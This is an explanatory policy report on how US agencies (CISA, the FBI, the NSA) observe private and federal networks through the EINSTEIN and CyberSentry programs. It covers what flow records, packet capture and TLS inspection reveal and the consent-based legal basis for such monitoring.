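# Government sensors and incident responders inside private networks, and what they can see

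## How a network can be observed and which US agencies do it

Governments observe computer networks they do not own in two main ways. An agency can place a sensor on a network in advance, usually with the owner's agreement, to detect suspicious traffic. It can also send people in after a breach to do incident response, which means finding, containing and removing an intruder. The United States does both. Its EINSTEIN program places sensors at the edge of federal agencies' networks, and its CyberSentry program places them inside companies that run critical infrastructure. How much an agency learns depends mostly on where its sensors or responders are and what the law lets them collect there. The same would be true at a company that develops AI, where the files most worth stealing are probably model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

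### One file transfer, watched from five places

Suppose an intruder has taken over an office computer. Late one evening, the intruder copies 20 gigabytes of design documents from the company's file server to that computer, packs them into an archive and uploads it to a rented server outside the company's network. The upload uses HTTPS, the standard encrypted web protocol, and takes a little under half an hour.

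The cheapest place to watch is the network edge, where the company's network meets the internet. Equipment there can keep flow records, each of which summarizes one connection without its content. For the upload, the record would look roughly like this:

`198.51.100.5:51544 → 203.0.113.80:443, TCP, 22:04:10 to 22:31:52, 20.1 GB sent`

That line shows that 20 gigabytes went to an unfamiliar address at night, which may be enough to start an inquiry. It doesn't include a file name or user name. It may not even identify the computer, because most companies put many machines behind a few shared public addresses, and a sensor on the internet side records only the shared address. Flow records are small, so an agency can keep them for a long time and search them when it learns, months later, which addresses an attacker was using.

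A sensor at the edge can also match signatures, which are machine-readable patterns of known malicious traffic, such as an address, a domain name or a string of bytes from a particular piece of malware. The sensor raises an alert when passing traffic matches one. If the rented server is already on the list, the alert comes within seconds. Signatures only cover attacks that somebody has seen before, so there is no alert if the intruder rented the server last week, and a sensor that only matches signatures keeps no record of the upload. Encryption limits matching further, because a pattern of bytes inside the documents cannot match once they are encrypted.

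Full packet capture records everything sent over a link, including content. This one upload would take up 20 gigabytes of disk, so organizations that capture busy links tend to keep the recordings only briefly. While a recording exists, an analyst can re-examine old traffic, for instance by running this month's signatures over last month's packets. In this case the analyst could read the opening of the connection, but the 20 gigabytes that followed would be encrypted.

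None of these methods, applied at the edge, picks up the documents' earlier move from the file server to the office computer, because that traffic never left the building. A sensor on an internal link could record it, and perhaps also the intruder's progress from machine to machine in the preceding days. Internal sensors use the same tools as sensors at the edge, but covering a large company is difficult because it has many internal links and a sensor records only the ones it sits on.

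Host forensics, the examination of a computer's logs, memory and disk, can show which account logged in, which program opened the documents and when someone created the archive. It may also recover the archive itself. CISA's *Cyber Defense Incident Responder*, a federal job description, lists collecting "intrusion artifacts" such as malware among the core tasks. Defenders now receive much of the same evidence without touching the machine, through telemetry, the records that computers and security tools send about their own activity. If the documents had been in cloud storage, the provider's logs would show which account fetched which file and from what address, provided that the customer had switched logging on. An intruder with administrator rights can delete or falsify logs on the machine, but cannot easily alter a recording that a separate network sensor has already made.

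### What encryption hides

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts HTTPS traffic. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current version, whose stated aim is that only the two endpoints can read the data, even if an attacker controls the entire network between them. A government sensor on that network is in the same position as the attacker, whatever its purpose.

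The office computer and the server begin by agreeing on a secret over a connection that someone may be recording. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman, the office computer picks a random number *a* and sends *g^a*, the server picks *b* and sends *g^b*, and each side can then compute *g^(ab)*. The arithmetic uses a mathematical group chosen so that working backward from *g^a* to *a* is infeasible. An observer who has recorded both messages has no practical way to compute the shared value. The two sides use that value to derive the keys that encrypt everything after their opening messages.

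Both sides then discard *a* and *b*. This provides forward secrecy, which means that someone who records the traffic today and steals the server's long-term key next year still cannot read the recording. Older versions of TLS had an option without this property, and many companies relied on it. They gave a monitoring tool a copy of the server's long-term key so that it could passively read the company's own traffic. NIST, the US standards institute, lists intrusion detection, troubleshooting and fraud monitoring as the reasons for doing this. TLS 1.3 dropped the option, and according to a NIST guide by Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025), the change can disrupt the monitoring of internal traffic.

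NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* demonstrates several ways to regain visibility into encrypted traffic, which it divides into passive and active inspection. A server can reuse one Diffie–Hellman key for a limited period and share it with the monitoring tool. Rescorla notes that the 2026 edition of the TLS 1.3 standard forbids this reuse between connections, which appears to rule out the method for anyone who follows the standard strictly. A machine can instead export the keys of each connection to the tool. A device in the middle can also end the connection, decrypt and inspect the traffic, and encrypt it again before sending it on.

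All of these methods require the network's owner to act, because a government sensor does not get the keys just by being on the link. The guide's methods also don't fit the example very well, because they concern servers in a company's own data center, and this upload goes to the intruder's server. The company would have to export keys from the office computer or force outgoing traffic through a decrypting device. A careful intruder will also have put a password on the archive before uploading it, so the decrypted connection would contain another encrypted file.

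TLS still leaves the addresses, ports, times and approximate amount of data visible, since it does not hide length. Applications can pad their messages to obscure their length, though this slows transmission somewhat and adds data. Rescorla acknowledges that observers can extract usable information from the length and timing of encrypted packets, most easily when there are few possible messages to tell apart, as with a video server that has a fixed catalog. Padding may disguise which web page someone read, but it does much less to hide a 20-gigabyte upload. To hide that, an intruder would have to spread it over time or over many destinations, or bury it in other heavy traffic.

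TLS 1.3 normally sends the name of the destination unencrypted in the first message, where an observer can read it. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), a standard from March 2026, describes a fix. The client encrypts the real name under a public key that the hosting provider publishes, and puts an innocuous name in the unencrypted part of the message. An observer then learns which provider the client is using but not which of the provider's sites. According to the standard, the server's numerical address, or an unencrypted lookup of its name, can still reveal the destination.

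TLS protects data in transit between two machines. The office computer holds the documents in readable form before the upload begins, and it keeps the connection's keys in memory during the upload. Anyone who copies one of those traffic secrets can compute all the later ones for that connection and read the rest of its traffic from a passive recording. Earlier traffic remains unreadable if the two sides have since changed keys and deleted the old ones. An agency with access to a single well-chosen host may therefore learn more than an agency that records every link between the network and the outside.

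### Observing, copying and changing

The word "access" covers at least three powers. Observing means learning what is happening on a network, and *visibility* refers only to this power. Copying means transferring data to the agency's own systems. Changing means altering something on the network, for example by deleting a file, blocking an address, or installing or removing software.

An analyst who reads the flow record of the upload observes it. An investigator who takes a forensic image of the office computer makes a complete copy of its disk, and so holds everything on it, including the employee's mail and any passwords the browser had saved. A responder who blocks the rented server's address at the firewall changes the network, and may do so without reading any documents.

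Some equipment enforces these limits physically. A passive tap on a fiber link diverts part of the light to a sensor, and the sensor cannot send anything back through the tap. A device that traffic must pass through can block or alter that traffic. Software on a host is the hardest to confine. A security program that runs with administrator rights and accepts remote commands can usually read any file, send it elsewhere and delete it. Agreements, settings and audit logs restrict an agency that operates such a program to observing, but people can change all three.

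Packet capture observes a network by copying its traffic, though a copy of encrypted traffic is of little use until someone finds the key. A sensor can leave the raw traffic with the company and send the agency only alerts, or it can stream everything to the agency's analysts, and the two installations might look identical from the outside.

### CISA, the FBI and the NSA

President Obama's directive PPD-41 (White House, 2016) sets out who does what after a cyber incident at a government body or a private company. For significant incidents, it names a lead agency for each kind of work.

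The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads what the directive calls asset response, which means helping the victim find the intruder's foothold, protect its systems and recover. The directive's text in the Cyber Policy Portal assigns this role to a Homeland Security center that CISA has since absorbed. CISA can compel federal civilian agencies to fix vulnerabilities through binding operational directives, a power that FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes as unique to CISA. Those directives do not bind private companies, so CISA mostly has to persuade them.

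The FBI leads threat response, the investigative work of gathering evidence, identifying the attackers and pursuing them. Unlike CISA, it can ask a judge for a warrant. A company that reports a breach may deal with two federal teams whose priorities differ somewhat, because the quickest way to clean a machine is often to wipe it, which destroys evidence.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, collects foreign communications and helps protect national security systems, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) defines as those that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. PPD-41 gives the NSA no lead role in a breach at an ordinary company and puts the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in charge of coordinating intelligence support.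 The NSA usually contributes what it knows about foreign attackers, much of it gathered abroad, and this information tends to reach the victim through CISA, the FBI or a published advisory.

These roles have been fairly stable. CISA (2025) kept asset response and threat response as separate lines of effort in a draft update of the national response plan, and cautioned that the plan was a flexible structure rather than a step-by-step manual.

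### When interception is lawful

A federal agency needs a legal basis to record someone's traffic. The United States Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2023), usually called the Wiretap Act, makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a wire, oral or electronic communication unless an exception applies. The penalty is up to five years in prison, and the ban covers federal employees as well as private persons.

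To intercept a communication is to use a device to acquire its *contents*, defined as any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". A full packet capture of readable traffic meets that definition. A bare flow record generally does not, and a separate statute on pen registers, devices that record who contacted whom, governs that sort of data. The files on a disk are mostly at rest, so an agency that wants to image the disk would ordinarily rely on the owner's permission or a search warrant. The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest, though, because the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012) found little consensus on when exactly an interception occurs.

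The same overview lists three ways law enforcement can lawfully intercept communications. One is a court order, which a judge grants for up to 30 days at a time on a showing of probable cause. The other two don't require a judge's approval and matter most for sensors and responders.

Under the consent exception, a government agent may intercept a communication if one of the parties to it has agreed beforehand. When a company invites an agency to put a sensor on its network, the parties are its employees and the people they write to, not the company itself. The Congressional Research Service says a subscriber's consent is not sufficient by itself, because the law protects the parties' privacy. Consent can be implied, however. Courts have held that a person who used someone else's telephone after hearing that the subscriber recorded calls had consented by using it. The natural equivalent on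 a computer network is a login notice telling employees that the company, and perhaps the government, monitors their traffic. Consent must also be free of coercion, and the federal exception does not protect against state law, which in some states requires every party to agree.

An intruder will not have agreed to anything, at least not knowingly, and for that case Congress added the computer trespasser exception in 2001, in the USA PATRIOT Act. It lets a government agent intercept an intruder's communications to, through or from a computer on four conditions, which the United States Code lists:

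- the computer's owner or operator authorizes the interception;
- the agent is lawfully engaged in an investigation;
- the agent has reasonable grounds to believe that the contents will be relevant to that investigation;
- the interception acquires only communications to or from the trespasser.

The first condition lets the owner refuse the interception. The last is hard to meet with full packet capture of a shared link, which collects everyone's traffic, so responders who rely on this exception have to isolate the intruder's connections first. The definition of a trespasser excludes anyone the owner knows to have an existing contractual relationship for access to the computer. An outside attacker who breaks into the office computer qualifies, but a contractor with a valid account who uploads the same 20 gigabytes probably does not, and the agency would need consent or a court order to intercept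 that traffic. In 2012, the Congressional Research Service found little judicial or academic commentary on the exception, which made it hard to say how courts would handle cases in between.

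## EINSTEIN: sensors at the edge of federal networks

EINSTEIN monitors traffic between US federal civilian agencies and the internet. It does not cover companies, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. This report includes it because it is the best documented government sensor program. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has published what the sensors record and for how long, the Justice Department has published the legal reasoning behind them, and congressional auditors have examined how much they could detect.

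### Three generations

DHS launched EINSTEIN in 2003, and CISA now runs it. The first version, EINSTEIN 1, collects flow records where agencies connect to the internet. If the office computer in the earlier example had belonged to a federal agency, EINSTEIN 1 would have recorded the 20-gigabyte upload and the address it went to, but nothing about the documents.

An agency can keep its own flow records, so the main benefit of a central system is comparing records across agencies. *Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System to Protect Unclassified Computer Networks* (2009), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes departments that ran separate detection systems with little or no coordination. Several departments could face the same attacker without knowing it. An analyst who holds every agency's records can search them all for one suspicious address.

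EINSTEIN 2 followed in 2009 and added signatures. Each sensor made a temporary copy of all traffic to and from the participating agencies, including its content, and scanned the copy while the original continued to its destination. When traffic matched a signature, the sensor sent an alert, which usually contained only header information, and stored the matching packets. The stored packets could include whole emails. The Office of Legal Counsel understood that the system would promptly delete everything else.

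Analysts examined the stored packets in a closed computing environment. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the National Cybersecurity Protection System (NCPS)* (2012) gives a 30-day limit for keeping packets there that turned out to be unrelated to a threat.

EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, which began in 2013, could also block traffic. DHS had first planned to install government equipment in internet providers' networks and check all types of traffic there against classified threat data. It dropped that plan in May 2012 because of the cost, according to *Information Security* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. DHS instead gave the providers indicators, such as malicious addresses and domain names, and the providers blocked traffic for their agency customers. By the time of the audit, the providers could filter email and stop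 computers from looking up known malicious domains, but they did not yet filter web content.

CISA retired EINSTEIN 2 and EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated in 2024. It kept EINSTEIN 1 as a common baseline but tells agencies not to rely on it as their only or main means of detecting intruders. At a September 2023 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Evaluating CISA's Federal Civilian Executive Branch Cybersecurity Programs* (2024), subcommittee chairman Andrew Garbarino had said that EINSTEIN had trouble with encrypted traffic and caught only what the government already knew to be malicious. He also said perimeter security was not enough because attackers can often evade it.

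CISA had asked for $425 million that year for the Cyber Analytics and Data System, a successor that would take over some of EINSTEIN's functions. Another program, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, supplies security tools that run inside agencies' networks and send data to a government-wide dashboard. CISA's monitoring of federal agencies has moved from the edge of their networks toward the individual machines inside.

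The future of the remaining sensors is uncertain. The fiscal 2027 budget proposal gives no money to the National Cybersecurity Protection System, the wider program that includes EINSTEIN, according to AFCEA, an association for defense and intelligence technology professionals. The money may just have moved to the successor's budget line.

### What the sensors record

DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the National Cybersecurity Protection System (NCPS)* (2019) lists the fields that the system collects. The basic record of a connection consists of:

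- the source and destination addresses and ports;
- the communication protocol and, for the internet's control messages, their type and code;
- packet length;
- the time and duration;
- TCP flags, which mark stages of a connection such as its opening and closing;
- autonomous system numbers, which identify the larger networks, such as internet providers, that the addresses belong to;
- which sensor made the record, and whether it was receiving data.

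In 2019, CISA was adding fields from deeper in the traffic:

- web addresses, which can contain the names of files and computers (one of DHS's own examples also contains a user name and password);
- the text strings that identify a browser's or server's software;
- email headers, including the sender, the recipients, the date and the subject line;
- DNS queries and responses, which show the domain names that computers look up;
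- TLS certificates, which name a website, the organization behind it and the certificate's issuer.

DHS says these additions exclude the body of an email and the payload of a web search. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a subject line often shows what an email is about and many search engines put search terms in the web address.

Encryption limits the additions more than DHS's definition does. A sensor at the edge can read a web address or subject line only if that connection is unencrypted, and TLS 1.3 also encrypts the server's certificate. DNS queries are often still unencrypted, but they usually don't show who made them. An employee's computer typically sends its query to the agency's own DNS server, which passes it on, so a sensor outside the agency's network can identify only the server. DHS cited this as a reason analysts could not trace queries to individual users.

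CISA keeps selected metadata for 90 days even if it has no connection to any threat, so analysts can search about three months back for contact with a server that attackers have used. An intruder who last contacted the server four months ago would not show up. CISA keeps intrusion-detection data for three years, or longer if it still needs it.

Analysts may look at this data only when there is a sign of malicious activity, and they must start any search from a feature of a known or suspected threat, such as an email subject line. DHS gives the example of a fraudulent email campaign offering free tickets to a sporting event. An analyst could search the stored headers for the shared subject line to find out which agencies received the emails. CISA logs what users of the system do, and its privacy office periodically reviews a sample of the signatures. These controls restrict what people do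 with the metadata, but CISA already holds it.

A footnote in the 2019 assessment describes how an analyst can get from an email's header to the full message. If the header points to malicious activity, the analyst can retrieve the message from the detection system, provided that the system captured it, or ask the agency for it. The first route presumably closed when CISA retired EINSTEIN 2. The second doesn't require the sensor to record content, since the agency already holds its employees' mail in readable form. CISA can therefore use metadata to identify a message and then get its content from the network's owner, if the owner cooperates.

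### The 2016 audit

DHS had spent more than $1.2 billion on the wider program by the end of fiscal 2014 and projected a total of about $5.7 billion through fiscal 2018. GAO auditors compared the system with federal guidance on intrusion detection. They also reviewed the incident notices DHS had sent to five agencies, checked adoption at 23 large civilian agencies and interviewed three internet providers.

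The guidance recommends combining signatures with methods that detect departures from normal behavior, but EINSTEIN used only signatures. It had 228 sensors and more than 9,000 signatures, of which about 2,300 were active at a time. Every sensor had to use the same set, so DHS could not tailor the signatures to an agency.

The auditors checked the signatures' coverage of 489 vulnerabilities that researchers had reported in 2014 in five common programs: Adobe Acrobat, Flash, Internet Explorer, Java and Microsoft Office. The signatures provided some coverage for 29 of them, or about 6 percent. Coverage of individual programs ranged from 1.2 to 80 percent. The auditors also examined coverage of 12 advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who pursue a target over a long period) and judged it reasonable for eight and partial for four.

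The 6 percent figure probably makes the system look worse than it was. The auditors relied on evidence that DHS supplied about its signatures and did not report testing the sensors with actual attacks. A sensor with no signature for a vulnerability may still catch an attack that exploits it, for instance by recognizing the attacker's server. DHS officials said they had never intended to cover every vulnerability. They expected agencies' own detection systems to handle the common ones, while EINSTEIN concentrated on foreign governments, which often exploit flaws that nobody has announced yet.

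The officials themselves told the auditors that they could not identify such flaws until someone disclosed them, which weakens that defense. EINSTEIN later failed to detect the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, an espionage campaign that reached several federal agencies.

The auditors also found that the sensors missed some traffic. All 23 agencies had routed some of their traffic through the sensors, but not all had made sure that everything went through them. The agencies controlled the routing and didn't have to tell DHS when they changed it. Only five of the 23 were receiving the blocking service. In some cases, DHS and an agency disagreed about whether DHS had sent a warning.

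GAO concluded that DHS could not say what value the system provided, and DHS accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations. The detection and blocking functions GAO tested are now gone, but the routing problem could affect any sensor, including EINSTEIN 1. A network's owner decides which traffic passes the sensor and may not know about every connection.

### The legal basis: banners and consent

In January 2009, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that EINSTEIN 2 complied with the Fourth Amendment, the Wiretap Act and three other surveillance laws, provided that agencies consistently used log-on banners or user agreements in which employees consented to monitoring.

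Users must click "I agree" on the model banner, which states that they have no reasonable expectation of privacy on the system and that the government may monitor, intercept and search anything on it for any lawful government purpose. Agencies could write their own versions, but before the sensors could scan an agency's traffic, the agency had to certify to DHS that it obtained clear consent from users.

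The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Under Supreme Court precedent, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable. The opinion finds no such expectation in addresses and other routing information, because Internet users give that information to a provider to deliver their messages, much as callers give a phone company the numbers they dial. For the content of messages, the opinion relies instead on the banner, which tells employees that they have no privacy on the system and records their consent.

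The comparison with dialed numbers has been somewhat less secure since *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court declined to extend the same reasoning to records of a phone's past locations. It is also doubtful that the comparison ever covered subject lines, which are closer to content than to addressing, so the government has to rely on the banner for them.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Additional Questions Concerning Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System* (August 2009) deals with members of the public who email federal employees and have not clicked on any banner. The opinion interprets a section of the Communications Act to require consent from only one party, either the sender or the recipient. It cites in support a 1957 case in which the Supreme Court found no violation when the recipient of a phone call let the police listen on an extension. The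 lawyers acknowledged that the question was novel and that they had found no case law applying the section to cybersecurity.

One of the laws allows an internet provider to disclose records with the consent of its "customer or subscriber", and the opinion treats the government as the only customer for an agency's connection. It also concludes that federal law would override any state law with stricter requirements, because the state law would obstruct what Congress intended.

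In December 2015, Congress gave the program its own statute, *Federal intrusion detection and prevention system* (6 U.S.C. 663). It directs DHS to offer agencies the capability to detect and block threats in traffic to or from their systems, and overrides other laws that would stop agency heads from disclosing that traffic to DHS. A companion provision requires civilian agencies to use the capability. DHS may use what it collects only to protect information and information systems from cybersecurity risks, and it must ensure that users receive notice.

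This authority was due to end on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap funding package extended it (Defense One, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). It now expires on December 11, the date in the Senate Appropriations Committee's earlier draft (2026).

### Whether the reasoning would cover a private company

Much of the consent argument would carry over to a federal sensor at a private company, since the company can display a similar banner. The banner would have to mention the government, because an employee who has agreed to monitoring by an employer has not clearly agreed to it by CISA. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private employer that watches its own network, but it does apply once a federal agency receives the traffic. Courts also give the government more latitude in its own workplaces than elsewhere, but that latitude would not extend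 to a sensor at a company.

Consent is harder to establish for customers' traffic. Nearly every communication on an agency's network has a federal employee or the agency itself at one end, and the August 2009 opinion treats an agency as the recipient of messages sent directly to it. A company could perhaps claim to be the recipient of orders placed on its website. But a company that hosts email for other businesses carries messages between people who don't work for it and have never seen its banner, and neither the company nor its employees can consent for them.

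The argument about the internet provider's customer extends fairly easily to a private company, which is the customer for its own connection and can authorize the provider to disclose records about it. The argument that federal law overrides state privacy law is weaker there. Congress has an obvious interest in protecting federal systems from state interference, but it is much less clear that it intended to override state law for a voluntary sensor at a private firm. In a state that requires every party to a communication to consent to monitoring, the company would be taking a legal risk.

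The statute would not help either, since it covers only traffic to or from agency systems. The companion provision lets agency heads choose whether to apply the sensors to some systems that their agency neither owns nor operates, presumably those that contractors run for them. These provisions do not require an ordinary company to accept a sensor. The government would need the company's agreement and would have to exclude any traffic that the agreement could not lawfully cover.

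### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The government can also help private networks without putting sensors on them, by giving its threat data to companies that already handle their traffic. DHS did this through Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a voluntary program that grew out of a pilot for defense contractors. The program's services became part of the model for EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated. According to an early DHS fact sheet, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services*, an executive order expanded the program to critical infrastructure in February 2013.

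DHS gave sensitive and classified indicators to accredited communications companies, which used them to protect their paying customers. DHS's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* explains that one service blocked access to malicious domain names. If an employee at a power company clicked on a link to a domain on the classified list, the provider would stop the computer from reaching it, and the power company would not need to see the list. Some organizations received the indicators directly but could use them only to protect their own internal networks.

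By 2021 the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program was open to any organization based in the United States. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2021) names AT&T, Lumen and Viasat as the providers. When Viasat joined, HSToday reported that providers could offer detection and analyst services as well as blocking.

Little seems to have flowed back to the government. The 2021 fact sheet says the government collects no personally identifiable information through the program, which does not rule out collecting technical details of an attack or counts of blocked connections. An older description, CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, refers to sharing indicators "between" DHS and the providers, and says DHS assessed the program's privacy effects because it might collect personal information. An indicator can itself be personal information, such as an email address. None of these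 descriptions says the government has access to customers' traffic.

The arrangement protects customers' privacy, but it gives CISA much less of the comparative view that EINSTEIN provides. If a provider blocks the same attacker at ten companies, CISA may not learn which companies they were. The companies can tell CISA themselves, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that share threat data from some lawsuits. That protection lasts only until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

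It is unclear whether Enhanced Cybersecurity Services still operates. CISA does not appear to have announced an end to the service, but it has moved an older description of it to an archive of material that may no longer reflect current programs. The move is weak evidence that the service has ended, because the description was already out of date. The retirement of EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated in 2024 is perhaps stronger evidence, because that system used much the same method for federal agencies.

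## CyberSentry: sensors inside critical infrastructure companies

Through CyberSentry, CISA installs its own sensors inside private companies that run critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and water systems, and its analysts search the companies' internal traffic for signs of an intruder. This gives the government a much closer view than Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, through which it gave companies threat data but learned little about what they found with it. Companies join CyberSentry voluntarily and pay nothing. The program started as a pilot, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2021.

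### How the program works

CISA looks for CyberSentry partners that sophisticated attackers are likely to target and whose failure would have serious consequences. Goldstein (2022), then a senior CISA official, told Congress that the agency offered the program to "select critical infrastructure entities". A partner has to run both information technology (IT), such as email and file servers, and operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. An intruder may enter through the office network and then try to reach the machinery.

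After the company and CISA make an agreement, CISA places hardware and software at the company's facilities to observe its internal IT and OT networks. Several of the published cases involve contact with outside servers, so the sensors also pick up traffic that leaves the company. In a fact sheet, CISA (2023) requires each partner to provide "access to in-depth network traffic and other telemetry". That could mean anything from flow records to full packet capture, plus logs from individual computers, so the best evidence of how much CISA receives is what it has found.

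The detection technology is commercial, according to a 2023 blog post by CISA, so a company could buy something similar, but not the government's intelligence about foreign attackers. For example, if an intelligence agency discovers a server that a foreign government uses for break-ins, CISA can check its partners' traffic for the server's address while keeping the address secret. If CISA published it, the attackers would probably abandon the server.

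Analysts can also search a network for intruders before any alarm has confirmed one. *CISA*, an entry in HigherGov's database of government programs, mentions this practice, called threat hunting, alongside existing detection signatures in its description of the pilot.

When CISA's analysts find a problem, they notify the company and help resolve it. CISA can send people if the company asks. The company also gets a dashboard of its own CyberSentry data. CISA tells partners to keep their existing security tools and staff.

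In some published cases, CISA's partner cut off the infected machine itself. CISA therefore seems to observe and copy data, and to leave changes to the company. It clearly copies some data, because analysts at a laboratory in California have studied data from partners' networks. Neither the fact sheet nor the blog post limits how long CISA keeps the data, whereas DHS has published such limits for EINSTEIN.

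### What the sensors have found

Most of the public examples come from those two CISA documents. They are CISA's own success stories, and they don't name the companies or describe any intruders CISA missed. They are good evidence of what the sensors can detect, but they don't show how often the sensors catch an attack.

In one case, someone connected a malware-infected laptop to a partner's IT network. CISA's tools identified the malware and showed where the laptop had been connected, and its analysts then helped the partner find the laptop, which the partner had to remove. A sensor at the network edge probably could not have singled out the laptop, but CISA's sensor was close enough to narrow the search.

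CISA also found an infected human-machine interface, the screen and computer from which an operator controls industrial equipment. The partner had not patched or secured it properly. If the malware never tried to reach the internet, a sensor at the network's edge would have had nothing to detect.

In another case, a signature match led CISA to an attacker who was copying data out of a partner's network and downloading and running more tools to extend the intrusion. Within a few hours of the attacker's first access, CISA gave the partner a report on the exposed data and a preliminary analysis of the tools. The partner isolated the infected systems that evening.

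That report could not have come from flow records alone. CISA must also have had some of the traffic's content, logs from the computers involved, or the partner's own records. If the attacker encrypted the upload, any readable content that CISA captured probably came from an unencrypted internal link. CISA also knew that the attacker had run the new tools after downloading them, which suggests telemetry from the machine itself, although an analyst could perhaps infer this from the machine's later network activity.

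On another partner's network, CISA's tools detected "cleartext authentication", meaning that users or machines were logging in without encryption. A misconfiguration caused this, and CISA sent the partner instructions for fixing it. A sensor that detects such logins can usually also read the credentials, typically a user name and password. CISA does not say whether its equipment stored them. If it did, CISA would have had the means to log in and change things on a network that the program only observes.

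According to the fact sheet, CISA's analysts also noticed possibly malicious activity at partner sites, and they worked with the partners to trace it to insiders acting without authorization and stop them. An employee who misuses a valid account may never contact a suspicious server or install malware, so an edge sensor is likely to miss them. To catch them, analysts need to see how people and machines behave inside the company, which means watching ordinary employees too. The computer trespasser exception generally does not cover employees with valid accounts, so the monitoring has to rest on consent.

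CISA also cites its response to the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers reached many organizations through a tampered software update. Within a few hours, CISA had searched data from all its CyberSentry partners and identified which ones were at risk. As with EINSTEIN's flow records, it could do this because it already held comparable data from every participant. But the speed of this search is little evidence of CyberSentry's ability to catch such an intrusion early. CISA describes identifying exposed partners once it knew what to look for, and does not claim that the sensors discovered the compromise.

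During the Colonial Pipeline disruption of 2021, CISA similarly shared information with its pipeline partners and monitored for attackers.

### Cameras that contacted servers overseas

The most detailed example comes from Nate Gleason, who leads the program on cyber and infrastructure resilience at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that has supported CyberSentry since 2020. He testified in July 2025 at a hearing that the House Committee on Homeland Security published as *Fully Operational* (2026).

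CISA had asked the laboratory for a better way to detect beaconing, in which a compromised device contacts an outside server at intervals, often to get instructions. Each contact can be tiny and look like a routine software update, so tools that flag every regular connection produce many false alarms. Livermore's researchers built a test OT network, ran samples of beaconing malware on it and evaluated the commercial and open-source tools then available. They used the results to develop a method that caught subtler beacons and raised far fewer false alarms.

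Almost as soon as they applied the method to CyberSentry data in 2022, it flagged unusual beacons on one company's OT network. The analysts and the company traced them to a security camera made by Dahua, a Chinese manufacturer on a US list of communications equipment considered a security risk. Livermore then trained a machine learning model to recognize the cameras' traffic and ran it on the partners' data. Most partners had the cameras, and some networks had hundreds. Many were sold under other brands, including American ones, but used the same components and behaved identically.

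The traffic showed that the cameras were contacting suspected hostile servers overseas. Some were sending what appeared to be encrypted video. The analysts could see where the data went but evidently could not watch it. To learn what else the cameras could do, they had to get some and take the software apart. They found functions that could give an outsider a back door into any network with one of the cameras on it. Gleason did not report that anyone had used the back door.

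The first clue was a pattern of behavior, so signatures for known malware would not have found these cameras. The researchers also needed real traffic from working industrial networks, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. CISA later published instructions other companies could use to search for the cameras.

Sensors can often read more on an OT network than on an office network. Gleason wrote in answers after the hearing that operators seldom encrypt OT traffic, because encryption can slow the network, cause trouble for old devices and make monitoring harder. A sensor may therefore be able to read commands sent to a pump or valve. Sensors can read less when operators move data to cloud services, which use encryption heavily, or connect through encrypted remote-access tools.

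Gleason also described other activity that Livermore's analysts had seen on partners' networks, including theft of sensitive data, attempted extortion, attempts to deploy ransomware and cryptocurrency mining. The analysts had trouble establishing who was responsible. Partners told CyberSentry about at least some denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic to knock it offline. Perhaps the targets were public websites that the sensors did not cover.

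### What the statute allows

Congress gave CyberSentry its legal basis in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022 and amended a definition a year later, according to the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *CyberSentry program*. The law is section 665i of title 6, and PolicyRisk's *Cybersentry Program* reproduces all seven of its clauses.

**Request and consent (clause a).** CISA may monitor a company only "upon request and subject to the consent" of the owner or operator. CISA can approach a company and encourage it to ask, but it cannot order the company to take part. The statute sets no penalty for refusing.

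Under the Wiretap Act, the company's consent does not replace its employees' consent, and section 665i, unlike EINSTEIN's statute, does not override other laws. A partner would therefore ordinarily still need a login banner or user agreement like those EINSTEIN relies on.

**Who can join and what CISA does (clauses a, b and f).** A partner must own or operate industrial control systems that support national critical functions, CISA's term for functions so vital that their failure would have a debilitating effect on the country. The statute defines these systems as ones that monitor or control industrial processes such as manufacturing, production and distribution. The CISA director must also judge the systems to be regionally or nationally significant, and CISA must have the resources to take the company on. An AI developer would therefore have to qualify through physical equipment, perhaps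 its data centers' power and cooling systems, rather than through its models.

Monitoring can extend to "the information systems that support such systems". That plainly includes the workstation an engineer uses to adjust a turbine and less clearly includes payroll or email, although an attacker could use either to reach the engineer. The statute also allows "other cybersecurity services, as appropriate", so the agreement with each company probably matters more than this wording. CISA's examples include a laptop on a partner's IT network, and CISA does not suggest that the laptop had anything to do with industrial control.

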